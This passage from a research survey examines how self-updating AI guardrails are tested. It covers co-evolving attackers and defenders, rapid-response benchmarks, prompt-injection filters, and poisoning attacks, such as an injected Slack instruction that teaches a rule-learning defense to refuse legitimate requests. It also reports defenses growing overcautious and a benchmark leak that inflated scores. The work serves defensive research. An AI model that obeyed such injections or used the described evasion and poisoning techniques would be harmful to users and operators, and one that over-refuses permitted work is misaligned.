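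Qi and colleagues saved the attacker and the guardrail at seven points in training and ran every saved attacker against every saved guardrail, with up to 60 queries per harmful request. The guardrails stayed frozen during these tests, but the attackers could still adapt their prompts. The attacker with 150 strategies in its pool succeeded on 84% of requests against the guardrail saved when the pool held 50. Later guardrails resisted earlier attackers better, a pattern that indicates progress rather than cycling.

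The design probably helps prevent forgetting, because effective old strategies stay in the pool and can turn up again in later training, and each guardrail continues from the previous one. NetGuise's censor has neither safeguard.

A defender's progress against its training partner may not carry over to other attackers, so Qi and colleagues also kept some attack families out of training. They combined 30 strategies from those families with 100 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on successive saved versions of the guardrail. The attack success rate per prompt fell from 54% for the first version to 26% for the last. It fell only to 38% when the attacker evolved without feedback from the current guardrail, and to 49% when the pool stayed at 50 strategies. Training against an attacker that responds to the guardrail therefore seems to have improved its defense against kinds of attack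 it hadn't trained on.

The 26% is a lower limit on the guardrail's vulnerability to those families, because the prompts were fixed. Its average detection rate of 95.0% on nine public collections of harmful prompts is an upper limit for the same reason. A guardrail trained on a fixed set of examples from the final attacker detected 89.6% of the same prompts, so co-evolution improved the result by about five points.

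#### EvoSafety: fixed opponents and an outsider

EvoSafety's defender is a 3-billion-parameter model with a store of past attacks. For each prompt, it looks up similar attacks and writes a short safety message, which the system either places before the prompt or uses to decide whether to block the prompt. The attacker draws on a library of known jailbreak techniques. Over four rounds, Zhang and colleagues tested each new attacker and defender against fixed opponents, and both sides improved steadily.

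Fixed counterparts make scores comparable, but each fills in only one row or column of the matrix. In the three-family example, a tester who used only family C would see Defense 0 fail and Defenses 1 and 2 succeed. This would look like lasting progress until Defense 3 failed. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by using random combinations of techniques, including some from a library they had kept out of training.

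They also tested directly for forgetting by training the system further on the new techniques. When the defender placed its messages before prompts to Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate of the new attacks fell from 12.54% to 2.31%. The rate for earlier attacks went from 3.80% to 3.64%, and on two smaller models it changed by less than half a percentage point. This is good evidence that the additional training did not weaken the defense against earlier attacks, although the test covered only one extension, not a long series of updates.

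The results against an outside attacker are less reassuring. Jailbreak-R1 is a separately trained attack model, and EvoSafety's training did not use its techniques. Against the defended Llama-3.1-70B, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 21.66% of its test cases, while EvoSafety's own attacker succeeded on 4.03%. On the two smaller models, Jailbreak-R1's success rate was only about three percentage points higher.

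The two rates cover different requests, since each counts only those on which the attack had already beaten the undefended model. Jailbreak-R1 had beaten it on 59% of requests, and EvoSafety's attacker on all of them. Over all requests, the success rates would be roughly 13% for Jailbreak-R1 and 4% for EvoSafety's attacker. Jailbreak-R1, which the defense had not trained with, was much weaker than EvoSafety's attacker before the defense was added but about three times as successful afterward.

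Qi and colleagues found larger failures when they used DARWIN's attacker against four defended language models from two other co-evolution projects, MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment. The attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of harmful requests, with an average of 3 to 21 queries. They did not run the same attack on the versions of those models from before co-evolution, so the training may have helped. But what these defenders learned from their own training partners gave them little protection against a new attacker with 60 tries.

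## How are self-updating defenses for language models tested today?

Unlike the defenses in the co-evolution studies, which learned from a training partner, a deployed defense has to learn from attacks that outsiders have already carried out. Most current tests imitate this by showing the defense some successful attacks, letting it update, and measuring how many further attacks succeed.

### One example, then an update

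The design comes from RapidResponseBench, a benchmark released by Peng and colleagues in November 2024. It covers six jailbreak strategies, such as writing a request in cipher or steering a long conversation towards a forbidden topic. For each strategy, the defense learns from one set of attacks and is then tested on two others. One set applies the same strategy to new harmful requests, and the other uses a variant of the strategy, such as a different cipher.

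Peng and colleagues compared five ways of responding to an observed jailbreak. In each, a language model first writes imitations of the jailbreak, aimed at other harmful requests. The defender can then use the imitations to write text patterns that block similar prompts, retrain the guard model that screens inputs, train a simpler classifier, give the guard model examples to consult, or add a protective instruction to each prompt.

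Retraining the guard model worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the variants built into the benchmark, averaged over three language models.

Synthetic imitations supplemented the single example. With 1,000 attempted imitations per strategy, the attack success rate over both test sets was about 1.3%, compared with 12% when the guard model trained only on repeated copies of the example. False refusals hardly rose, but Peng and colleagues counted them on WildChat, the same collection of user queries that supplied the harmless training examples. They acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result.

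The benchmark relies on the provider later detecting successful attacks, and it fixes the attack variants in advance, so no attacker reacts to the update. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a provider responds might design new strategies around it.

### Four systems from 2026

Four newer systems automate more of the cycle. Two of them are SED, the rule library in *Self-Evolving Defense*, and SESG, the Sangfor production system that Ming and colleagues describe.

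The other two protect agents that use tools. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt-injection filter that writes new detection rules after it misses an attack. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HARD, which revises an agent's written security policy and a set of rules that block dangerous tool calls. The table compares their tests with the earlier benchmark.

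| Study | What the attacker knew | Who supplied the feedback | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Nothing about the update | A classifier that judged which attacks had worked | Attackers who react to the update |
| *Self-Evolving Defense* | The agent's responses to queries | The agent's own model, in a separate call | Adaptive attackers who can read the stored rules |
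| Ming and colleagues | Nothing about the update | Security staff who confirmed each new threat | Attackers who react to the update; longer conversations |
| Liang and colleagues | In one test, the learned rules and up to five yes-or-no answers | The benchmark, which supplied the missed attacks | Any new attack after the last update |
| Ruan and colleagues | In the adaptive tests, the agent's responses | A language model that judged training attacks | Learning during the adaptive attacks |

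### Learning while the attack continues

SED comes closest to a live test. Before each task, it searches its library for the three most relevant rules and adds them, along with the more general rules above them, to the agent's instructions. After the task, a judge reads everything the agent did and decides whether the agent caused harm. If so, the judge describes what went wrong, and the system writes up to three rules that specify when they apply, what to look for and how to respond. It merges duplicates and groups related rules under a broader one.

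The model's weights never change, and a successful attack can influence only later tasks. Each benchmark starts with an empty library, so the score includes the period before the defense has learned anything.

Two automated attackers tested SED with harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. AutoDAN-Turbo searches for jailbreak strategies, and X-Teaming uses several cooperating AI agents to plan a conversation. Both had access only to the defended agent's responses and had a fixed number of queries for each request. The table gives attack success rates, with the best result among four existing defenses for comparison.

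| Agent's model | Attack | No defense | Best existing defense | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

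SED's large gains were on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most vulnerable model. On the other two models, its lead over the best existing defense was less than four points in three of the four comparisons. With a few hundred requests, differences that small could be due to chance.

The rules helped more than stored attacks alone. Against AutoDAN-Turbo on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, retrieving stored attacks lowered the attack success rate from 98% to 42.3%. Turning those attacks into rules lowered it to 28.1%, and organising the rules into families lowered it to 17.8%.

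Another experiment separated the effect of continued learning from that of the rules already in the library. When X-Teaming attacked a GLM-5.2 agent, it succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defense, 13.4% with a library that stopped learning after 100 requests, and 9.4% with one that kept learning. Most of SED's benefit therefore came from what it learned in the first 100 requests.

The four-point gap may understate the value of continued learning because it includes the first 100 requests, which the two libraries may have handled identically. The percentages are consistent with 75, 43 and 30 successful attacks in a stream of 320 requests. If those counts are right and the libraries differed only after the first 100 requests, continued learning prevented 13 successful attacks in the last 220, a gap of about six points.

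The comparison measures learning against an attack method that stays the same from one request to the next, so it does not show how SED would perform if a different kind of attacker arrived halfway through. *Self-Evolving Defense* acknowledges that the rules may not cover attacks very different from the earlier failures.

### Why the average depends on the length of the test

A defense that learns usually fails most at the start, so its average success rate depends on how long the test continues. Suppose attackers succeed *B* times in the first *n* attempts and at a constant rate *q* after that. Over *T* attempts, the average is

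$$\bar a_T=\frac{B+q\,(T-n)}{T}$$

In a hypothetical example, a learning defense lets through 10 of the first 20 attacks and none after that, while a fixed defense lets through 5% of attacks throughout.

| Length of test | Learning defense | Fixed defense |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 10% | 5% |
| 200 attacks | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 attacks | 1% | 5% |

The learning defense fails ten times in each test, but it looks twice as bad in the shortest test and five times as good in the longest. If a single successful attack can do irreversible damage, those ten failures matter more than the average. The early failures may also recur whenever attackers introduce a new kind of attack, which a long test with only one kind can hide.

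SED's published results do not show this dilution. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 10 of 100 requests in a short stream and on 17.8% of the full set. Most of the early requests in the short stream got through while the library was nearly empty, and only a few isolated attacks succeeded later. Successful attacks on SED took a median of 11.5 rounds of refinement, compared with three on the undefended agent.

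### Updates inside companies

Ming and colleagues, some of whom work at Sangfor, give the most detailed account of updates in production. When a threat gets past the guardrail, security staff confirm it and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Software then takes about five hours to write training data, three to check it and six to retrain the model. Some updates need eight more hours of training. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

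The 16 to 24 hours begin when staff take up the threat, which may be long after the first successful attack. The system looks for unreported harmful topics by comparing conversations with its training data and finding groups of conversations that are unusually different from that data. It sends a group to the staff only after the group reaches at least 30 similar conversations.

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's automated process closed 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, after two failed attempts. The count covers only threats that somebody noticed, so it does not show how many went undetected.

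"Closed" also has a narrow meaning here. The updated guardrail had to reach an *F1* score of at least 95 out of 100 on a fixed test for the new threat, without losing more than five points on any earlier one. F1 combines missed attacks and false refusals:

$$F_1=100\times\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

*TP* is the number of harmful inputs the guardrail catches, *FN* the number it misses, and *FP* the number of harmless inputs it blocks. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs, a guardrail can get an F1 score of 95 either by missing 95 harmful inputs and blocking no harmless ones, or by catching every harmful input and blocking 105 harmless ones.

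The six updates that Ming and colleagues report in detail did better than the minimum. For example, F1 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty rose from 21.6 to 99.0. Ming and colleagues also tested every version on all six threats, which would have exposed a cycle of forgetting. The final model scored at least 96 on each threat, probably because every update retrained the model on data from all the earlier threats.

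Three more test sets came from published attacks that Sangfor had not used for training. The final version scored between 92 and 97 on these, so the guardrail had not merely memorised the company's own traffic. But these attacks were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who queried the new guardrail until something worked would be a much harder test.

AI laboratories face the same problem. Anthropic researchers helped create RapidResponseBench, and Peng and colleagues suggest using bug bounties and monitoring to find jailbreaks early. They add that monitoring is more likely to work if people try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before using it for something dangerous.

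OpenAI's update cycle for its Atlas browser agent relies on an in-house automated attacker, which lets the company find weaknesses before outsiders do. As in the co-evolution studies, a defense that resists this attacker may not resist others.

### Testing on the attacks that taught the defense

Updates look better if the test includes the attacks that prompted them. Liang and colleagues built a benchmark of 200 prompt injections in nine families. The injections use false details that seem to belong in the document, such as a changed contact address, rather than obvious commands. A filter learned from its failures on 100 of the cases, and four new rules remained after checks for excessive blocking. Over all 200 cases, including those 100, the attack success rate on three agents fell from about 78% to 39%.

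The system had learned from half of those cases. In three families, which contained 75 of the 200 cases, attacks almost always succeeded before the update and almost never after it, even in cases the system had not seen. Attack success rates hardly changed in most of the other vulnerable families. The cases came from ten templates, so the unseen attacks in a family may have closely resembled the ones the system learned from.

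In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues kept learning and testing separate. They introduced the families one at a time and measured detection only on the 100 unseen cases, where the rate rose from 16% to 30%. When the system received all its failures at once, it found no acceptable rule, because each new rule had to match every example supplied and the examples were too varied.

The improvement looks less useful when broken down by attack family. Ten of the 14 newly detected cases came from a family of attacks that had never succeeded against any of the three agents, even without a defense. The other four came from a second family.

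### Who tells the defense that it failed

Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, an existing defense that retrains when a prompt looks unusual. Misinformation about territorial sovereignty read like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard did not recognise the successful attacks and never updated. Its F1 score on that threat was only 18.8.

Judging an attack afterwards may be easier than stopping it in progress. SED uses the same language model as agent and judge, but the judge sees the whole sequence of actions. GuardAgent, an existing defense in the comparison, checks each action before it happens. It used the same underlying model but stopped few of the adaptive attacks, and AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 87.8% of the time. This supports the assumption behind rapid response, although GuardAgent also lacked SED's growing library, so the timing of the check may not explain the whole difference.

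The judge can also mistake harmless tasks for harmful ones, which causes false refusals. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the score on harmless tasks was 66.9% without stored rules, 64.7% with a frozen library and 63.1% when SED kept learning. Some harmless tasks included a suspicious step, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge called those tasks harmful, and the new rules then blocked similar ones.

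Results also depend on which model writes the rules. Ruan and colleagues tested HARD on attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory. With GPT-5.5 writing the rules, the attack success rate fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack also fell, from 57.8% to 7.2%. With GLM-5.2, attack success fell to 13.9% and task completion rose to 85.9%. Judged by attack success alone, the GPT-5.5 version would look clearly better than no defense.

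### Who moves last

HARD learns from one half of a benchmark and then stops changing. For direct prompt injections, in which the user's own request is malicious, it learned from the agent's failures on 82 tasks, and Ruan and colleagues tested it on 83 others. The attack success rate fell from 66.3% to 12.1%, according to their main table. (Their text gives the final figure as 15.4%.)

In a second test, an attacker refined each prompt using the agent's responses and a judge's comments. HARD lowered the attacker's success rate only from 36.1% to 26.5%. If this test also used 83 tasks, which fits the percentages, the attacker succeeded on 30 without a defense, 25 with the best handwritten defense and 22 with HARD. The two tests differed in difficulty even without a defense, so the relative reductions are a better comparison than the final success rates. HARD removed about four-fifths of the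 successes in the first test and about a quarter in the second.

The gain was larger in another adaptive test, where the attacker spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests. HARD reduced the attack's success rate from 30.9% to 12.1%, and a version that revised only the written policy reduced it to 4.8%. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the blocking rules handled the obvious attacks during training, which left less to learn from when revising the policy.

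In both adaptive tests, the attacker adapted after HARD had finished learning. Liang and colleagues let both the attacker and the defense adapt. They gave an attacker the text of CAITLYN's four learned rules and up to five tries to rewrite each injection the filter had blocked. After each try, the attacker learned only whether the filter had blocked the new version.

Of 113 blocked injections, 50 could not escape because the rules matched text that the attacker had to keep. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 past the filter and ran out of tries on 25. The escape rate was 34% over all the blocked attacks, or 60% over those the attacker could usefully rewrite. The attacker had only five tries per injection, far fewer than the 800 queries per target that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

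Liang and colleagues then gave the system the 38 attacks it had missed. It added one rule that caught all of them, while false alarms on harmless text rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. They concluded that continued adaptation rapidly closes such gaps. But they measured detection on the same 38 attacks that had produced the rule, and they did not let the attacker adapt to it.

The attacker escaped in 38 cases before the update and in none after it. If the attacker had rewritten its prompts again, more might have escaped, and the defender might then have added another rule that stopped them but caused more false alarms. The experiment ended after the defender's move, so it cannot show whether escapes would become rarer over time or false alarms would keep rising.

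## Can an attacker turn the learning against the defense?

CAITLYN's last update caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless text. That damage was unintended, but an attacker can cause the same kind on purpose by *poisoning* the defense, which means feeding it inputs chosen to make it learn the wrong thing. An attacker can therefore corrupt what the defense learns next, as well as exploit what it misses today.

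### What a poisoner may want

An attacker who only wants to get through now can ignore the learning. Others want to weaken the defense for later or make it block legitimate users. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) separates these aims in a classification of attacks that researchers still use. An "integrity" attack lets harmful inputs in, and an "availability" attack keeps legitimate ones out. Either kind can work by influencing the training or by exploiting mistakes the system already makes.

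A spammer can weaken a spam filter that counts words but ignores their order by first sending harmless messages that contain the scrambled words of a planned advertisement. If the filter retrains on these messages as legitimate email, the advertisement will later look legitimate too.

Autograph, a system that wrote rules to block computer worms, looked for computers that behaved as if infected and derived its rules from their traffic. In 2006, Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok described how an attacker could scan the network to look infected, then send traffic resembling ordinary requests to a legitimate service. Autograph would learn to block that service's real users. Chung and Mok called this an "allergy attack". A test that counts only the harmful traffic that gets through would miss it.

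### A spam filter that learned to block ordinary email

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) measured this kind of damage on SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter. It assumes that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's incoming email. The attacker can put any text in their emails, but the filter always learns from them as spam, which is the correct label.

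SpamBayes first gives each word *w* a raw score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

$$P(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

Here *s_w* is the share of spam emails in the training data that contain the word, and *h_w* is the share of legitimate emails that do. Suppose there are 5,000 of each, and a word appears in 5 spam emails and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09. If 101 attack emails containing the word are added to the spam, its score rises to 0.68. One email can hold a whole dictionary, so the attacker can raise the scores of almost every common word at once.

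Nelson and colleagues started with 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and added 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total. When each attack email contained 90,000 words taken from online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The attack barely changed how the filter classified spam, so a tester who measured only how much spam got through would have noticed very little. But the attack was easier to spot than its small share of messages suggests, because at 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained more than six times as many words as all the original emails together.

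A narrower version of the attack targeted one email that the attacker expected, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guessed some of its words and put them into 300 spam messages. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words correctly, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the target emails.

Theory puts a limit on how much poisoning any learner can be sure to survive. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li about an attacker who has complete control of a share β of the training examples. In general, such an attacker can stop a learner from reaching an error rate of ε if

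$$\beta\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For a target error rate of 5%, the attacker needs to control about 4.8% of the data. SpamBayes failed badly when its attacker controlled 1%, even though that attacker could not choose the labels, so much of the weakness came from the filter's own method.

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defense called *Reject On Negative Impact*. Before learning from an email, the filter trains small trial versions with and without it, and discards the email if it makes the trial versions noticeably worse at classifying other messages. In a small experiment, this defense caught every dictionary email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not pick out emails aimed at a single target message, because that message had not arrived yet and the filter could not test the damage to it.

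### Malicious inputs that affect their neighbours

An attack on SpamBayes does harm only after the filter is next retrained, but Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) found in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that an attack on some image classifiers can do harm within a single batch. (Tong Wu, who led this work, and his team are not the group behind NetGuise.) Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to each incoming batch, usually to cope with blur, snow or other ordinary image changes. Tent, one of the six methods they attacked, makes the model's predictions more confident, much as Dent does.

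All six rescale the signals inside the network using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the current batch:

$$z'=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The result for one image therefore depends on all the others in its batch. Suppose a batch has 200 images. Across the 190 ordinary ones, a signal averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and in each of the attacker's 10 it has a value of 20. The batch's mean becomes 1 and its standard deviation about 4.5, so an ordinary image with a value of 1 is normalized to 0 instead of 1. Repeated over many layers, such shifts can change the label of an image the attacker hasn't modified.

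Wu and colleagues searched for malicious images that would make the model give one chosen image a particular wrong label. With 10 malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against every method on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added blur, noise and similar faults. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded only 23% to 26% of the time with 10 malicious images, and needed 40 to succeed more than 80% of the time. Malicious images could also cause errors more broadly. On ImageNet-C, 20 of them raised one method's error rate on everyone else's images from 48% to 79%.

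The tests of transductive defenses described earlier would not have shown this, because the attacker changed every image in the batch and the score covered only changed images.

The attacker in these experiments knew the model's current parameters and could see the other users' images, which Wu and colleagues suggest might require a malicious insider. In most of the tests, the malicious images also didn't have to look normal. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. Their attacker knows only the original model and the answers to the attacker's own queries, and uses those answers to train an imitation of the changing model. Under these limits, the adaptation methods were "more robust than previously believed", though still open to attack.

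Su and colleagues also point out that a malicious image can spoil the rescaling of one batch without causing a lasting change in what the model has learned. An experiment that measures damage only in the batch containing the attack cannot distinguish this temporary effect from a lasting one.

Partial remedies exist. Wu and colleagues used an adversarially trained model and mixed the batch's statistics with fixed ones from training. Giving the fixed statistics a weight of 60% cut the success rate of attacks with 20 malicious images to about 20% on ImageNet-C, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. An attacker could still succeed by using more malicious images. *MedBN* (2024) proposes another adaptation method designed to withstand malicious images, and tests it mainly against an attacker who knows the defense and the correct labels.

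### How one attack taught SED to refuse

The most direct evidence about language models comes from Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. They attacked SED, which writes a new rule whenever its judge classifies an action by the agent as harmful.

The agent worked in AgentDojo's simulated version of Slack, a workplace chat service. Noor and Jiang hid an instruction in content that the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, the judge correctly labeled this harmful, and SED wrote a rule. The right lesson was to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted content, but SED could instead learn to treat all membership changes as suspicious. The attacker needed no access to the rule library.

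They then froze the library and gave the agent five legitimate requests to add or invite people, along with four unrelated tasks. They did this ten times with Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model. In the comparison runs, SED had learned from a different, ordinary injection, so any difference in results came from this particular lesson rather than from having rules at all.

| | SED without the poison | SED after one poisoned episode |
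|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership requests completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs in which at least one of these failed | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

When the agent had no rules, the original injection worked in all six places where it was hidden. Against the poisoned defense, it succeeded in none of 60 attempts, a perfect result as measured by attack success rate.

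In a second batch of ten runs, all ten were again affected, but 52% of the legitimate requests were completed, compared with 36% in the first batch. Noor and Jiang attribute the difference to variation in the hosted models, which gave different answers from run to run even at the setting meant to make them repeatable. The five requests in each run also shared one library, so the 50 results carry less information than 50 independent trials would, and the count of affected runs is more reliable than the completion rate.

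One poisoned episode was enough, and adding more did not broaden the rule. The completion rate recovered to between 60% and 65% as SED handled further harmless tasks, but the rule stayed in the library and still hurt performance on requests to add several people at once.

### Where the attack failed

Noor and Jiang also tried to corrupt SED more directly, and failed in five ways:

- They tried to get an injected instruction copied into a rule, but SED wrote a general defensive rule and left the attacker's text out.
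- Extra memories did not push a useful rule out of the search results, because SED ranks rules by relevance.
- Planting related rules did not trick SED into merging them into an unsafe one.
- Fake logs and receipts claiming that harm had occurred fooled the judge in none of ten cases.
- Splitting a harmful act into innocent-looking steps did not hide it from the judge in any of three cases.

These tests are small. An attack that failed ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, and an attacker who kept refining the fake receipts might do better. Still, the tests suggest that SED's weak point is turning a correctly identified attack into a general rule.

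The successful attack also required the agent to obey the injection at least once. Nemotron obeyed in 15 of 16 trials across the Slack setting and a simulated bank, and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model, obeyed in 13 of 16. Two stronger models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, never obeyed it in 16 trials each, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted all 16 injections in a separate banking test. Without a harmful episode to learn from, SED wrote no rule, so the poisoning failed.

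This protection may be weaker than it looks. An attacker needs only one success, and an agent that follows one injection in a hundred would probably have passed these tests. Noor and Jiang do not report searching for injections tailored to the stronger models. Nasr and colleagues used that kind of search to get past defenses that had resisted fixed attacks.

The precondition also means that SED is easiest to poison where it is most useful. *Self-Evolving Defense* reports one of its best results on the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where SED cut the success rate of AgentDojo's injections from 49% to 0.42%. An agent that follows nearly half of all injections gives SED many attacks to learn from, but it also gives a poisoner many chances. A model that rarely follows injections has less need for SED's rules.

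### Wrong lessons without an attacker

SED can also poison itself, as it did on AgentHarm when its judge misclassified harmless tasks as harmful. In Noor and Jiang's harmless test scenarios, the judge sometimes flagged sensitive but legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague from the same company or summarising a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

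Other results suggest that it is not rare for learning to make a defense stricter. In the SED tests, applying 14 rules learned from AgentHarm's harmful tasks to its harmless ones raised refusals from zero to 5.1%. *Membrane*, the safety memory mentioned at the start, learned from 12 live streams of attacks that were new to it. It got better at stopping the attacks in nearly every stream, but false refusals rose in 11 of the 12, in the worst case from 5.1% to 17.0%.

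#### Feedback that a deployed defense would not have

A benchmark can hide self-poisoning if it gives the defense labels showing which episodes were harmful. Noor and Jiang found this in SED's released code for AgentDojo. AgentDojo has a built-in checker that tests whether the agent did what each injection was meant to achieve. Graders use the results to compute the attack success rate, but the released test also used them to choose which episodes SED would learn from.

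No such checker exists in deployment, because nobody has written down in advance what the attacker wants. A real judge will miss some attacks, so SED would learn nothing from them, and it will flag some harmless episodes as attacks. Using the checker would have left both kinds of error out of the experiments, so Noor and Jiang used SED's own judge to choose the episodes.

This finding seems to conflict with the SED paper, which states that the judge receives neither the benchmark's expected answer nor its attack label. Both accounts could be true if the judge analysed each episode without that information while the checker decided what to store. Either way, SED may have achieved its 0.42% on AgentDojo with better feedback than it would get in deployment. The finding concerns only the AgentDojo test, not the results on adaptive jailbreaks.

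Nobody has published results for that test with both kinds of feedback, so it is unknown how much the leak inflated the score. Membrane's developers made this comparison on their own system, in which a separate model normally reviews each episode without seeing the labels. Replacing that model's verdicts with the true labels changed the final F1 score on HarmBench by at most 1.6 points. This is reassuring for Membrane, but judging whether a chatbot answered a harmful request may be easier than judging whether an agent's action was authorised.

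However, perfect feedback would not have stopped Noor and Jiang's poisoning. The attack on the private channel really happened, so the checker would have passed it on for the defense to learn from too.

### Two attempts at a repair

Noor and Jiang tested two ways to keep new rules from becoming too broad. The first, taken from Membrane, shows SED both the attack and a similar but legitimate request when SED writes the rule.

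The second is a gate that checks each rule before SED stores it. A language model invents eight legitimate requests of the same kind as the blocked action, and the gate tests whether the rule would refuse them. It also checks whether the rule takes into account who asked for the action. If the rule is too broad, SED can rewrite it up to twice, and the new version must still detect the original attack. The gate resembles the trial training that Nelson and colleagues proposed in 2008, but it generates test cases near the suspected damage, which addresses the gap in trial training that let through emails aimed at a single target.

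The table gives the share of legitimate requests completed.

| | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| With a matching legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the gate | 88% | 60% |
| Never poisoned | 100% | 100% |

The original injection stayed blocked throughout. Neither repair is clearly better, since each does better on one of the two models and the gap on Nemotron is within the margin of error. The figures for gpt-oss-120b cover only two tasks that it could do reliably, and they do not fit ten runs of two tasks, so it is unclear how many results they are based on.

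The gate's practical advantage is that nobody has to supply the legitimate example. It also worked better on requests to add several people at once, which succeeded in eight of ten Nemotron runs, compared with three of ten for the single example. But the model that invented requests for the gate was given four types of membership request to write, including requests to add several people. That model never saw the test tasks, but the gate's designers knew which kind of action was at risk. A deployed gate would have to identify the kind of action at risk for every new attack.

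The agent still over-refused in seven of the ten Nemotron runs with the matching example and in five with the gate. One rule was still too broad after both rewrites. In other cases the rule correctly made a clear exception for requests from the user, but the agent refused anyway because the request looked so much like the attack. Catching these refusals would require testing how the agent behaves with the rule in place, since no check of the rule's wording can detect them.

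### Poisoning a memory that stores both sides

Membrane builds the first of these repairs into its memory. Each entry describes a type of attack and the similar requests that the defense should allow. Without this pairing during learning, false refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm.

Membrane's developers tested poisoning in two separate experiments, each with 20% poison. The attacker controlled the feedback that Membrane learned from but could not see inside the system. When the attacker passed off harmful requests as safe, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. When the attacker passed off safe requests as harmful, false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

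The percentages are consistent with 240 decisions per test, which would mean the poison let through one more attack in the first experiment and caused 11 more false refusals in the second. False refusals also rose in the first experiment, from 5.0% to 9.2%, even though the attacker was trying to make the defense more lenient. Neither intended effect appeared with 10% poison.

An attacker who could write entries straight into the memory did more harm. At 20% poison, false refusals reached 32.1%, while the attack success rate never went above 2.5%. The developers brought false refusals back to 10.8% by giving entries from unverified sources a tenth of the usual weight.

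That remedy depends on the poison coming from outside the defense's learning process. Membrane gives full weight to whatever its own learning process writes, but in Noor and Jiang's attack, SED's own learning process wrote the harmful rule.

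## What would a fair test protocol look like?

The poisoning of SED showed that a defense can stop every attack in a test and still fail its users. A fair test has to measure both how well the defense stops attacks and how well it serves users, and run long enough for attacker and defense to adapt to each other. Several proposals address parts of this problem.

### Scoring whole sessions

Pfister and colleagues propose a threat model called D-SEC (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model), which scores attackers and users separately. Its unit is a *session*, a series of prompts from one person who sees each reply before writing the next. An attacker's session ends when an attack works or the attacker gives up. A user's session counts as completed if the defense blocks none of its prompts. There are three main measures:

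- **Attacker failure rate (AFR):** the share of attackers who never succeed.
- **Session completion rate (SCR):** the share of user sessions with no blocked prompt.
- **Attacks per exploit (APE):** the average number of prompts that a successful attacker sends.

If *N* is the number of prompts in a session, *B* is 1 for a blocked session and 0 otherwise, and *A* and *U* stand for attackers and users, then

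$$\mathrm{AFR}=P(B^A=1),\qquad \mathrm{SCR}=P(B^U=0),\qquad \mathrm{APE}=\mathbb{E}\left[N^A\mid B^A=0\right]$$

Suppose four attackers send 3, 5, 20 and 40 prompts, and only the first two succeed. The AFR is 50% and the APE is 4. The APE leaves out the 60 prompts from the attackers who failed, so it can make a defense look easier to beat than it is.

The data come from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. In a randomised version that ran in October and November 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. The table shows the results for GPT-4 acting as a general chatbot.

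| Defense | Attacker failure rate | Attacks per exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1.4 |
| Short instruction to keep the password secret | 20% | 4.7 |
| Second model checks the conversation | 39% | 13.9 |
| Filter for certain words | 43% | 16.4 |
| Long, detailed instruction | 93% | 33.9 |
| All of these combined | 78% | 86.6 |

More players failed against the detailed instruction alone than against the combination that included it. This is probably because only players who had beaten all three of the stronger single defenses reached the combination, so it faced better attackers. Even with no defense (top row), 11% of players failed, presumably because they misunderstood the game or lost interest.

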